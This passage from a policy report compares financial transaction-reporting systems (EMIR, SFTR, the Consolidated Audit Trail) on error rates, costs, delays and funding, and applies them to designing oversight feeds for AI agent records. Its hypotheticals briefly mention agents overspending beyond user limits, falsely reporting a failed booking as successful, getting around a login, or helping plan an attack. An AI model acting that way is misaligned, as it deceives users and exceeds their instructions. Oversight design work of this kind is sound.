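| EMIR: blank or abnormal end date | About 11% (mid-2024) | About 2% |
| SFTR: no partner report | About 45% (early 2024) | About 28% |
| SFTR: collateral details don't match | 70–78% (most of 2024 and 2025) | About 65% |

Part of the improvement in the EMIR figures since mid-2024 comes from firms learning new rules. In April 2024, a revision known as EMIR Refit changed what firms had to report and how. Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*, an article by a seller of reporting software, says that 20% of records had errors serious enough for rejection at the launch, compared with 1.4% before it. The rate later settled between 1% and 2.5%, which is no clear improvement on the old system. Even so, the fall in unpaired reports from 30% to little more than 10% is large, and it continued well after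 the launch.

Securities loans, which SFTR covers, have proved harder. The securities pledged as collateral can change daily, and the two parties may not record each change at the same time. ESMA says the share of one-sided SFTR reports is too high. A mismatch can be trivial, so these figures don't mean that two-thirds of the collateral data is useless. But anyone working out who would be left holding which bonds if a bank failed would need the very details on which the reports disagree.

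ESMA gives no comparable overall rate of problems for MiFIR, under which firms reported about 9.2 billion transactions in 2025. It gives the share of each type among the problems it found, but these shares don't measure how common problems are overall.

The European Central Bank has its own tools for tracking banks' exposure to derivatives, but according to ESMA's report, the poor quality of EMIR data is still a significant obstacle to using it fully.

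### Error rates in the Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has far lower error rates. Its processor, FINRA CAT, calculates the rate by dividing the number of errors in brokers' reports by the number of records it processes. FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) gives a rate for July 2026 of 0.09% for stocks and 0.05% for options. FINRA CAT reported June rates of 0.18% and 0.20%.

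Five years earlier the rate for stocks was about 1%. Before it would retire its older audit trail, FINRA required error rates in the CAT to average no more than 5% before correction and 2% after correction over at least 180 days. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2021) gives the results for October 2020 to April 2021, which the table shows as failure rates.

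| What failed | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks on each record | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Links between events inside one broker | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Links between two brokers | 0.92% | 0.16% |
| Links between a broker and an exchange | 0.49% | 0.13% |
| Links between off-exchange trades and their trade reports | 0.66% | 0.47% |

Links between brokers failed about 30 times as often as links inside one broker, so records of AI tasks that pass through several companies may also be hard to link. The overall error rate after correction was 1.01%, higher than any figure in the table, presumably because it also counted late reports.

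Late reports cause most of the days with the worst error rates. On February 17, 2026, brokers' options reports contained about 680 million errors in 28.4 billion records, or 2.4%, according to FINRA CAT's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026). All but about 94,000 were late reports. A week later there were only 1.2 million errors in total. Firms can't correct lateness, but they can repair broken links between records, and usually do. On March 2, the failure rate for options orders that brokers received from other brokers fell from 1.76% to 0.02% after corrections.

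An industry-wide average can also hide a serious gap. If one large broker had caused most of the February lateness, regulators would have started the week with almost no record of what its customers did, while the monthly error rate stayed low.

The CAT's error rate and EMIR's unpaired share measure different things, so the hundredfold gap between them does not mean the CAT is a hundred times better. A stock order usually ends within a day, whereas a swap can last for decades, and both sides must regularly update its valuation. The CAT also has one processor, while EMIR reports go to several competing repositories.

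Error counts need checking too, because the processor can also make mistakes. US stock markets close early on a few days each year, and the CAT's software once failed to recognize one of those days. It marked reports of events between 1:15 and 4:15 p.m. as late when they were on time, according to FINRA CAT's *Transaction Checkpoint* (2021). For nine months up to March 2021, the system also left some events out of brokers' monthly scores, though FINRA CAT's *Report Card* (2025) says the effect on the overall rate was minimal.

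### Errors that lasted almost ten years

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined two banks in March 2019 for misreporting transactions since November 2007.

| | UBS | Goldman Sachs International |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2007 to May 2017 | November 2007 to March 2017 |
| Incomplete, inaccurate or late reports, including missing ones | 86.7 million | 213.6 million |
| Reports of transactions that were not reportable | 49.1 million | 6.6 million |
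| Total errors | 135.8 million | 220.2 million |
| Fine | £27,599,400 | £34,344,700 |

More than a third of UBS's errors were reports it should not have sent. A regulator that counted only missing records would have overlooked these extra reports, which also distort totals. Goldman's errors included 9.5 million transactions that it never reported, according to Business Standard.

The FCA found the same weaknesses at UBS and Goldman. Both banks managed system changes badly, kept poor reference data, and did not properly test whether their reports were complete and accurate. Reference data is stored information, such as a customer's code, that software copies into each report. One wrong entry can spoil every later report that uses it without making any of them look odd, which helps explain how the number of errors reached the hundreds of millions.

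Validation, the automatic checking of records as they arrive, can't catch a plausible but false value. The CAT has the same limitation, and FINRA CAT provides a form for firms to report their own mistakes.

Old errors are also hard to repair. The CAT's quarterly process for linking late records covers only trading days in the past three years, according to the National Law Review. If a firm discovered a fault as old as those at UBS and Goldman, most of its corrected records would fall outside that period.

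### What brought improvement

Better formats and automatic checks probably did the most to improve EMIR data. Since 2024 every repository has used the same file template, and a global code now identifies types of derivative that previously had no standard identifier. ESMA credits automated controls at the repositories for the fall in outdated valuations. Such controls cost little to run, and the firm learns the result while its staff can still find the original trade.

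Follow-up with particular firms seems to help too. In one round, 18 national regulators contacted 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half for 149 of those problems (65%). ESMA attributes this largely to the regulators' intervention. But the regulators chose these firms because their data was unusually bad, so some would have improved anyway, and ESMA gives no comparison with firms that regulators did not contact.

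Regulators' use of the data also creates pressure to correct it. ESMA decided in late 2024 to use MiFIR transaction reports for calculations that can lead to the suspension of certain kinds of trading in a share. Errors that nobody had needed to fix could now produce a wrong decision. When ESMA compared volumes from these reports with those from an older system, agreement was only 90%. Officials then followed up with the trading venues and firms behind the largest gaps, and agreement rose to 99%.

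The evidence that penalties improve reporting is weaker. The 2019 fines came to about 20 pence per error for UBS and 16 pence for Goldman. Jones (2019), in *UK markets watchdog fines UBS 27.6 million pounds for reporting failures*, notes that UBS had already paid a £100,000 fine over transaction reporting in 2005. Its later errors began two years after that. In 2024, EU regulators took only two actions over EMIR reporting, one in Finland and one in Germany, and none over SFTR. The EMIR actions led to a single fine of €90,000. EMIR data improved during this period without heavy fines, although firms may still have feared them.

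Two-sided reporting makes errors visible but does not correct them. SFTR requires it and has the worst matching rates of all. Firms object that it doubles the cost, since two companies must prepare and check reports about one trade. That is probably an exaggeration for a dealer, which needs a reporting system anyway, but the second report may be a real burden for a manufacturer that uses a few swaps a year.

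European rules let such a company delegate its reporting to another firm, often the bank on the other side of the trade. This saves money but weakens the check, because two reports produced from the same bank database will match even when the data is wrong. In 2025 ESMA asked the industry about removing duplicate reports or moving to a "report once" system, and firms broadly supported simplification. Requiring only one side to report would save firms money, but regulators would lose their best way to estimate how much data is missing.

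### Finding missing AI records

Only the AI company would report a conversation with its model. The user may keep a copy, but a government is unlikely to make millions of users file reports. If a fault in the company's software accidentally dropped 5% of conversations from a monitoring feed, the other 95% could still arrive on time with every field filled in, and the measured error rate would be zero. UBS and Goldman missed errors in their own reports for years, even though the trades they were reporting had another party.

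An authority would therefore need some other source to compare with the feed. Four substitutes seem feasible.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Common faults, if the auditor draws the sample from records outside the feed | Rare omissions |
| Cloud and payment records | Large differences between the computing a company used or billed for and the activity it reported | What the missing conversations contained, and use on the company's own hardware |
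| Test accounts | Missing or wrong records of things the authority's own staff did | Kinds of use that the staff didn't imitate |
| Signed logs | Records that someone changed or deleted later | Events that the company never logged, and entries that were false from the start |

An auditor who samples conversations from the feed itself will never find a missing one, however large the sample. If the sample comes from an outside source and a share *p* of records is missing from the feed, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one gap is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% of records are missing, 300 checks will find a gap about 95% of the time. When one in 100,000 is missing, 300 checks will almost certainly find nothing, and the auditor would need about 300,000 for the same 95% chance. Audits are therefore good at detecting software faults that drop many records, but they are unlikely to detect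 the deletion of a single conversation.

Billing records are a useful check on reported data because companies that charge by the token have a financial reason to count tokens carefully. If a company billed for 10 billion tokens in a month and its reported conversations account for 9.2 billion, about 8% of the billed activity is missing from the feed. Smaller gaps would be harder to interpret because they could also come from repeated attempts, refunds or differences in what counts as a billable token. It would also be hard to trace particular conversations, because an invoice may show only a monthly total.

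Test accounts come closest to giving officials a second record to compare with the company's. Officials could use 300 ordinary-looking accounts to ask an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under $700, note what it did each time, and then look for those bookings in the company's data feed. This would show whether the records arrived and whether they included the price limit. However, a company might recognize the accounts and log their activity with special care. Officials also can't easily test an agent that a business uses only inside its own systems.

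In a signed log, each record includes a short code that software calculates from the record before it. If someone alters or removes a record, the later codes no longer match. The company must also give an outsider the latest code, say every hour, because otherwise it could rewrite the log and recalculate all the codes. These steps reveal later tampering, but they would not have caught UBS's or Goldman's errors, which were in the reports from the start.

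For purchases, the authority could also use a booking site's own records. If the site can identify 950 purchases by one company's agents, and the company's feed contains 855 of them, the authority can estimate that the feed is 90% complete for such purchases. This is the same calculation as for the two banks, with the same weakness if the site and the company miss the same cases. It also does not cover agents that only give advice.

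### When the meaning of a label changes

AI records can also mislead even when every record is correct. Suppose a company's monitor flags 1,000 of a million agent runs in March for exceeding the user's instructions. In April the company installs a new version that ignores overspending of less than 15%, and the monitor flags 600. The $780 ticket to Lisbon, 11% over the limit, would count in March but not in April. A regulator's chart would show a 40% improvement even if the agents' behavior had not changed. Validation would find nothing wrong because each flag has the correct format.

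Recording the monitor's version with every flag would at least show the analyst when the monitor had changed. A better precaution is to test the old and new versions on the same sample of agent runs before switching. If the old one flags 1,000 and the new one 600, the analyst knows the drop came from the monitor. The ratio could change later, though, if agents start to misbehave in ways that only one version detects.

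The EMIR revision caused a similar break, but regulators could require firms to fix it. Firms had 180 days to update about 12 million open contracts to the new standard, and by February 2025 only 2% still needed updating, according to Cappitech. This was possible because the contracts still existed and someone could look up the terms. An AI company can relabel an old conversation only if it has kept the text.

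Other errors arise when software turns free text into fields. A program might record "ideally under $700" as a firm limit, and a format check would miss the error because 700 is a valid number. An agent might also tell its user that a booking succeeded when the payment had failed. If the feed takes the outcome from the agent's reply instead of the payment system's response, it will record a sale that never happened. When a payment request times out and the agent tries again, the log may show two purchases even though the traveler paid only once.

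Written incident reports would avoid some of these errors, but they need checking too. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report major computer failures, and ESMA receives some of those reports. ESMA says it has no proper tool for processing them and therefore no effective first layer of validation.

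## What large reporting systems cost and why estimates fail

### The bill for the Consolidated Audit Trail

When the SEC approved the plan for the CAT in 2016, it estimated that the central database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than four times that amount. An SEC notice (2025) describes how they then cut that budget.

| Date of the figure | Year it covers | Operating cost |
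|---|---|---|
| 2016 (estimate) | A typical year | $55.8 million |
| November 2024 | 2025 | $249 million |
| May 2025 | 2025 | $228 million |
| November 2025 | 2025 | $188 million |
| December 2025 | 2026 | $156 million |

The last of these figures comes from the *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) of CAT LLC, the company through which the exchanges and FINRA own the database. That budget set aside $25.8 million for cloud computing in the first quarter of 2026 alone, nearly half of what the SEC had expected the whole system to cost in a year. An update, CAT LLC's *CAT 2026 Budget* (2026), cut another $4.2 million, partly because January trading was lighter than forecast.

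Inflation accounts for some of the gap. Even after two years of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $118 million in 2016 dollars, roughly double the estimate.

Of the $188 million budget, about $122 million was for cloud services, $54 million was for the FINRA subsidiary that operates the system, and the remaining $12 million or so was for administration and other costs. Building the system cost much less than running it has. According to the SEC's March 2026 order on funding, development cost about $131 million in 2016 dollars, more than half of which went to a first contractor's system that the exchanges wrote off in 2019. By the end of 2025, the exchanges had spent another $883 million on operations. An agency that estimated only the cost of building an AI database would leave out most of the total cost.

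The SEC's 2016 order also estimated that building and running the CAT for its first five years would cost between $159.8 million and $538.7 million. The SEC puts the actual cost for 2019 to 2023 at $566 million in 2016 dollars, 5% above the top of that range. That total leaves out $32 million that the exchanges will bear themselves, and including it raises the overrun to 11%. The period also starts before brokers began reporting. From 2021 to 2025, when the database was performing most of its intended functions, the same accounts come to $764 million, 42% above the top of the range.

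### Ten times the records

The 2016 plan put the CAT's expected intake at more than 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. By 2024 the daily intake was about ten times as large, at 611 billion events. Records and events may be counted differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Much of the growth came from options. One stock can have hundreds of options, each with its own expiry date and price, and a dealer's software may revise its quotes on all of them whenever the stock's price changes. SEC staff found that the typical number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

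The cost of handling each event fell as the volume grew. Dividing the CAT's cloud fees by its events gives the unit cost.

| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Cloud cost per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

The 2016 estimate of $55.8 million to run the database and take in 14.6 trillion records works out to about $3.80 per million records, counting all operating costs and not only the cloud. In 2024 the equivalent figure was about $1.10 in 2016 dollars. The planners overestimated the cost of handling a record by a factor of more than three but underestimated the number of records by a factor of more than ten, so the bill was about three times their estimate.

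The SEC and some in the industry disagree about whether trading volume is enough to explain the overrun. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) attributes it largely to increased trading. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, objects that the CAT's costs began to fall in 2025 while trading kept breaking records. The SEC replied that from 2021 to 2024 costs had risen broadly in line with the number of shares traded. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the trade group SIFMA, blames the system's funding and governance.

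Citadel's argument is stronger, at least for 2025. By the SEC's measures, the markets grew at least 21% that year and the cost of the CAT fell 15% after inflation. The cost probably fell mainly because the SEC changed its rules in December 2024. It stopped requiring the operator to link options dealers' quotes into order histories and allowed cheaper storage for some old files. High volume made the original requirements expensive, but regulators could have dropped some of them years earlier.

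The exchanges expected these changes to save about $20 million in the first year, and later raised the figure to $30 million. Even people who run the system and know its costs can be wrong by half about how much a set of changes will save.

Forecasts of future costs are no more reliable. The SEC projected the CAT's budget from past cost growth, but the growth rate depends on the years chosen. Costs grew 8.5% a year from 2021 to 2024, fell 2% a year from 2022 to 2025, and fall 8.2% a year from 2023 to 2026. Applying these rates to the 2026 budget and allowing for savings already approved gives a 2028 cost between about $125 million and $177 million. The SEC prefers the middle rate, which gives $143 million.

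Rules unrelated to reporting can also raise costs. The SEC expects a rule that lets stock prices move in smaller increments to add $4.1 million a year to the CAT's costs, because traders will revise their orders more often. An AI feed would face the same problem on a larger scale. If a company released a model that took twice as many steps to do the same job, the authority's costs could rise sharply even if the law and the number of users stayed the same.

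### Which requirements cost the most

In December 2025 the exchanges asked the SEC to relax seven requirements. Their proposal is unusually useful evidence because it gives a price for each one.

| Requirement to relax or remove | Annual saving in cloud fees | One-time cost of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Long retention of certain data | $23.5–32 million | $165,000–265,000 |
| Re-processing of late data | $14–19 million | $250,000–500,000 |
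| Collection of customer and account details | $4–6 million | $2.5–3.5 million |
| An online query tool | $2.5–3.5 million | $135,000 |
| Early linking of each day's orders | $2–3 million | $225,000 |
| The previous, faster timetable | $1.5–2 million | $200,000–400,000 |
| Exchanges' reports of rejected orders | $0.5 million | $75,000–150,000 |

Retention and late data account for more than three-quarters of the savings. Shortening retention would pay for itself in about four days. The amount of data in storage is roughly the daily intake multiplied by the number of days the database keeps it, so a retention period that seemed affordable at 58 billion records a day became very expensive at 611 billion.

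Late data is expensive because a few missing records can force the operator to rebuild order histories it has already linked. The SEC approved the package with modifications in March 2026, but the final rules still require the operator to process late records every quarter, so the saving on late data may be smaller than estimated.

Linking itself is cheap. The early linking run, which gave regulators a provisional version of each day's order histories, cost about $8,000 to $12,000 a day in computing. The exchanges said their own regulatory staff didn't need it. The SEC can still order a run for particular days at about the same price.

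Volume explains only part of the cost. The part of the CAT that held customer and account information was tiny compared with the quotes, but it accounted for $24.5 million of the operator's fees and another $6.5 to $9 million in cloud fees, together about a sixth of the $188 million budget. Abolishing it would have cut the operator's total fees by only $15 million, because the operator planned to raise other charges. A government that wanted to keep the identities of AI users in a separate, protected database should expect that database to cost far more than its size suggests.

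Announced savings can also overlap. The exchanges estimated that the December package would save $55 to $73 million a year, including $7 million in operator fees, but warned that some of this overlapped with relief the SEC had granted in September. In March 2026 the SEC announced that it had cut as much as $94.1 million from the 2025 budget, according to MLex's *US SEC says it cut up to $94.1 million* (2026). Then in November it proposed to run the CAT itself, which would save more than $100 million a year, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Together, the three figures would eliminate the entire first 2025 budget. The $100 million probably includes cuts already made, since taking that much off the 2026 budget would return it to about the 2016 estimate.

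### What reporting costs the firms

The CAT's budget leaves out what brokers and exchanges spend on preparing their reports. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the industry would spend about $2.4 billion to set up CAT reporting and $1.7 billion a year after that. The annual figure is about thirty times the estimate for running the central database. The $1.7 billion overstates the added cost because firms were already spending nearly as much on older reporting systems, some of which the CAT has replaced. The estimate is also ten years old and relies partly on what firms reported in surveys. But even if the added cost were only a tenth of the annual figure, it would exceed the CAT's 2026 budget.

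Much of this spending is on routine work. For example, the SEC's November 2026 proposal would require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and to keep the logs for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The SEC's budget for the database would not include what firms spend on this work.

Firms' costs also limit how far a regulator can cut its own costs. The exchanges first drew up a larger package that would have saved $70 to $90 million a year. It would have abolished the code that identifies a customer across brokers and shortened the time for processing links from four days to two. The clear consensus among the brokers they consulted was that these two changes would save the CAT a lot of money but impose compliance costs on firms. The shorter period would presumably have left brokers less time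 to find and fix their mistakes. The exchanges kept the four-day period and replaced the customer database with a cheaper way of producing the codes, which gave up roughly $15 million a year in savings.

In Europe, overlapping rules add to the expense. A firm that trades a derivative on an exchange may have to report it under both MiFIR and EMIR, in different formats and to different recipients. Rule changes also cost money. The 2024 revision of EMIR raised the number of reportable fields from 129 to 203, and for each new field a firm has to find the data in its systems, test the reporting and have somebody correct errors.

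ESMA's 2025 consultation on simplifying transaction reporting treated overlapping regimes and frequent, badly coordinated changes as major causes of cost. One option was to assign each kind of instrument to a single regime. The more ambitious "report once" option would replace several reports with one common template. It might be cheaper in the long run, but firms would first have to rebuild systems that many had only just rebuilt for EMIR. In the UK, the FCA made a more modest proposal in November 2025. It would reduce the fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52 and exempt some products altogether, which the FCA estimated would save firms more than £100 million a year.

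For AI, the total cost would depend heavily on who has to report. A handful of large model developers could probably adapt the logs they already keep, and each would pay for the conversion once. If every business that deploys an agent had to report, thousands of them would need software, staff and a way to correct errors, even though the government's database might cost the same in both cases.

### An estimate for AI records

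Public figures on AI use are patchy, so any estimate for an AI feed needs wide margins. OpenAI counted about 18 billion messages a week to ChatGPT in July 2025, or 2.6 billion a day. Use has grown since then, and other companies also run large services. This estimate uses a round figure of 10 billion interactions a day across the industry, counting a request and its reply as one interaction. The other assumptions are also round numbers.

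| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Interactions | 10 billion a day |
| Size of each record | 5 kilobytes, or about 800 words |
| Amount that a model reads | 1,000 tokens of each, which is most of the text |
| Price of reading | $0.10 per million tokens, typical of a small, cheap model in 2025 |
| Price of storage | $0.02 per gigabyte per month |
| Retention | One year |

The feed would add 10 billion × 5 kilobytes, or 50 terabytes, a day. After a year the authority would hold about 18 million gigabytes, and storing that much would cost around $4.4 million a year. Backups, security and staff to run the system would increase this cost, perhaps several times over.

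Processing the interactions with a model would cost about 83 times as much as storing them. At 1,000 tokens per interaction, the model would have to process 10 trillion tokens a day, which would cost $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is more than twice the CAT's entire 2026 budget.

An AI estimate based on the CAT's unit cost would be far too low if a language model had to read the conversations. Ten billion interactions a day is 3.65 trillion a year, only 2% of the CAT's volume in 2024. At the CAT's $0.88 per million records, they would cost about $3.2 million a year. But that rate covers only the handling of short records in fixed fields, and having a language model read the conversations costs about $100 per million. The number of records, which pushed the CAT over budget, is therefore a poor guide to the cost of AI records, which depends more on the length of the text.

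The estimate may well be too low. In October 2025 Google said its services were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. That is over four times the volume assumed here, from one company and more than a year ago. Much of it is repetition, since a model usually reprocesses the earlier part of a conversation whenever the user adds a message, and some of it is images and video. An authority would not need to read the repeated text, but it would need to give the model reading the records instructions about what to look for, and a page of instructions with every record could nearly double the bill.

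The price per token is just as uncertain. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, and a large customer might negotiate a discount. But a cheap model may fail to detect subtle behavior by an agent, and reading everything with a stronger model at $3 per million tokens would cost about $11 billion a year.

Answering new questions also costs money. Once the CAT has linked a day's orders, an analyst can search them for a new pattern fairly cheaply. Suppose a model has read a month of AI conversations for signs of overspending, and officials then want to know how often agents got around a login. If the first reading didn't record logins, the model has to read the month again, for another $30 million. Late data creates a similar expense in the CAT, where re-processing costs more than every other item in the savings table except retention.

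### Agents and sampling

Agents change the estimate more than growth in ordinary chat does. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to finish a task, and each step adds as much text as one chat interaction. Its log is then 200 kilobytes, or 40,000 tokens for a model to read. The table keeps the total at 10 billion interactions a day but assumes some of them are agent tasks.

| Share that are agent tasks | New data per day | Storage per year | Reading everything, per year | Reading a random 1%, per year |
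|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 terabytes | $4.4 million | $365 million | $3.7 million |
| 5% | 148 terabytes | $13 million | $1.1 billion | $11 million |
| 20% | 440 terabytes | $39 million | $3.2 billion | $32 million |

If one interaction in twenty becomes an agent task, the cost of reading the interactions triples. Agent tasks then account for two-thirds of the cost, so ignoring chats would save only a third.

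The wording of the reporting rule could have an even larger effect. Software usually sends the model the whole history of a task at every step. If the rule requires only each step's new text, a 40-step task at 1,000 tokens per step produces 40,000 tokens. If it requires everything the model received, the first step produces 1,000 tokens, the next 2,000, and so on up to 40,000. The total for *n* steps with *k* new tokens each is *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or 820,000 tokens in this example. The second wording would make the feed about 20 times as large without adding any information, although a sensible operator would strip out the duplicates.

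Sampling reduces the cost of reading records in proportion to the share read. Reading 1% of the records costs a little less than storing all of them, and for many purposes 1% is far more than an authority needs. Suppose agents and chatbots exceed their instructions in one interaction in 100,000. A random sample of a million interactions a day would cost about $100 a day to read and would contain around 300 cases in a month. That is enough to estimate the true rate to within about 11%, if the model identifies the cases correctly. People would still have to check some of its judgments, which would add to the cost.

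A sample that small would miss almost all of the rare interactions that could lead to disaster. If ten out of 10 billion daily interactions involved an agent helping to plan a serious attack, the sample would include about one such case every three years. Finding most of them would require screening every interaction. An authority could leave that screening to the companies' own monitors, but it would then depend on the companies' thresholds.

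Asking for less text may save more than any of this. If a rule covered only handovers and outside effects, the 40-step task might produce six short records with fixed fields instead of 200 kilobytes of text. If 5% of interactions were agent tasks, that would come to 3 billion events a day. At the CAT's 2024 unit cost, handling them would cost about $1 million a year in cloud fees, compared with $730 million for a model to read the agents' full logs. A new system would cost more per record at first, since the CAT spreads its expenses over far more records, but even at twenty times the CAT's unit cost, handling the events would be much cheaper than reading the logs. However, the companies would have to turn the text into fields.

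## Delays, ownership and funding

### Twelve years from rule to full operation

The SEC proposed the CAT on May 26, 2010, twenty days after the flash crash, according to its web page *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The agency adopted the rule in July 2012, and the exchanges reported full implementation in July 2024.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges write a plan | July 2012 to September 2014 | 26 |
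| SEC reviews and approves the plan | September 2014 to November 2016 | 26 |
| Exchanges hire a first contractor, then drop it | November 2016 to February 2019 | 27 |
| FINRA takes over, and brokers start to report | February 2019 to June 2020 | 16 |
| Reporting widens in phases | June 2020 to July 2024 | 49 |

More than a third of the twelve years passed before the exchanges hired anyone to build the database. The 2012 rule gave them 270 days to submit a plan. They wanted to collect bids first so that the plan would contain realistic prices, and the SEC extended the deadline twice. The SEC then took as long to approve the plan as the exchanges had taken to write it, partly because the exchanges kept amending the draft and asking for exemptions from the rule.

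In January 2017 the exchanges chose Thesys Technologies to build the CAT over FINRA, which had also reached the final round of bidding. Thesys was an affiliate of Tradeworx, a trading firm that had already built a market data system for the SEC. The plan required the exchanges to start sending data by November 15, 2017, but two days before the deadline they asked for another year. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, refused. The exchanges started a year late anyway, with a system that still lacked some required functions. In February 2019 they replaced Thesys with FINRA, whose subsidiary still runs the CAT.

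Clayton's refusal had little effect because the SEC had no one else to build the database. Penalizing the exchanges might have made them try harder, but it would not have immediately produced a working system.

Large brokers were due to start reporting in November 2018 but started in June 2020, 19 months late. The pandemic explains only about two of those months, since the SEC moved the start from April 20 to June 22 to give firms time to adjust. Most of the rest followed from the trouble with Thesys, because brokers could not finish their own software until they knew what files the central system would accept.

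FINRA needed only 16 months, but it had already run an older audit trail for two decades, and many brokers already reported to it. Brokers started by reporting simple stock and options orders, then added more complicated orders in 2021 and most customer details in 2024. This phasing made the new system useful before it was complete, and FINRA retired the older audit trail in September 2021, nine years after the rule.

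The SEC also proposed financial penalties for delay in September 2019 and adopted them the following year. If the exchanges missed a milestone, they could recover less of their spending from brokers, and none of it if they were more than 270 days late. The exchanges reported meeting the next three milestones on time, but did not report meeting the last one, originally due at the end of 2022, until July 2024. The easier milestones came first, so this record is weak evidence that the penalties worked.

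Even the end date is somewhat arbitrary. SIFMA's *Government in the Dark* dates full operation to June rather than July, and some brokers had another year to link orders within their own firms. The SEC had also granted enough exemptions for the exchanges to meet every remaining requirement.

### Who set the requirements and who paid

The SEC decided what the CAT had to do, but the exchanges and FINRA, now 29 organizations, owned the system and voted on how to build it. Each exchange has one vote on the operating committee, and the SEC has none, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). A company that owns several exchanges therefore has several votes. The exchanges always planned to charge brokers for much of the cost, but brokers have seats only on an advisory committee and can't vote.

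If the SEC wants a new kind of search that costs $20 million a year, it can get it without paying from its own budget. The exchanges can complain, but they expect to recover much of the money. The brokers have the strongest reason to ask whether the search is worth having, but they have no vote. This probably helps explain why expensive rules on retention and late data lasted so long.

In 2023 the SEC approved a formula for dividing the cost of the CAT. The formula divides the CAT's budget by the number of shares expected to trade, counting each ordinary options contract as 100 shares. If the budget were $150 million and the market traded five trillion shares, the charge would be $0.00003 a share, or 3 cents for a trade of 1,000 shares. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange would each pay one cent. The SEC also let exchanges pass their share of the charge on to their members,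 so brokers could pay all three cents.

This formula gives firms little reason to send fewer records. Much of the CAT's volume comes from options quotes that never lead to a trade, and dealers pay nothing for those. The plan approved in 2016 would have charged brokers by the number of messages they sent. That would have discouraged unnecessary messages, but also some useful quotes, because dealers can offer investors better prices when they update their quotes often.

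The exchanges did have some reason to economize, because they lent the CAT the money to operate until brokers began paying in late 2024 and couldn't be sure of getting it all back. In May 2026 one exchange filed a fee to collect costs from before 2022 that brokers had still not paid, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). So some brokers are paying for work they never had a vote on.

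### The court ruling and the new formula

On July 25, 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the 2023 funding order. The American Securities Association (ASA), which represents regional financial firms, and Citadel Securities had brought the case. The judges found that the SEC had not adequately explained why exchanges could pass their whole share of the costs on to brokers, when the 2016 plan had assumed that both would pay. They also faulted the SEC for relying on its 2016 economic analysis after costs had risen far above the estimates. They did not decide whether the SEC had the power to create the CAT.

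The exchanges proposed a replacement six weeks later, and the SEC approved it on March 16, 2026. The new model also charges the brokers that execute trades, but each exchange promises not to create a new fee to recover its own share. An exchange could still raise an existing fee, though it would risk losing business to rivals.

Collecting the money remains cumbersome. The committee that runs the CAT sets one fee, which the exchanges then put into effect on the CAT's behalf through their own filings (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2026).

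The court's ruling may have added pressure to cut the CAT's costs, which fell sharply around the same time, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the drop. Some of the savings began earlier, with the rule changes of December 2024, and a new SEC chairman who disliked the cost took office in April 2025.

### The proposal for the SEC to take over

In August 2026, *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Doherty, 2026) reported that the SEC was considering direct control of the audit trail. *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Lyudvig, 2026) linked the review to calls from SIFMA and FINRA for changes in funding and oversight. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that hundreds of comments on the April concept release showed a common wish for the agency to take more responsibility. According to MLex, the SEC was also checking whether it had the resources to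 do so.

On November 20, the SEC formally proposed repealing the 2012 rule and ending the exchanges' joint ownership. Under a new rule, 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data to the SEC or to an organization it chooses, and Congress would provide the money each year. Comments on the proposal, File S7-2026-40, are due by January 25, 2027. The SEC has set no date for a final rule.

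The industry broadly agrees that Congress should fund the CAT. According to Legis1, SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX, a smaller exchange company, all told the SEC they favored this. In its letter *Concept Release on CAT and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026), SIFMA argued for reform and called the SEC's review long overdue. It also calls the CAT's decision-making insular. SIFMA later welcomed the SEC's proposal, as Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. The ASA welcomed it too, though its main complaint is about investors' privacy.

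All of these organizations either pay for the CAT or represent firms that do, so their support for another source of funding is unsurprising. SIFMA also suggests that FINRA's subsidiary could keep running the database under the SEC, which would avoid a second change of operator. Nasdaq and Cboe want all the exchanges to have equal access to the data, since exchanges use it to police their own members and would no longer own the system that holds it.

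Congress could fund the CAT without using taxpayers' money. Under Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC collects a small fee on sales of securities and sets the rate so that the year's fees roughly match its appropriation. Adding the CAT's $156 million budget to the SEC's recent appropriation of about $2.1 billion would raise the fee by about 7%. Exchanges and brokers would presumably pass most of that on to investors who sell shares. The main change would be in control over spending, because the agency that wants a new search would have to ask Congress for the money or cut something else.

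### The risk of yearly appropriations

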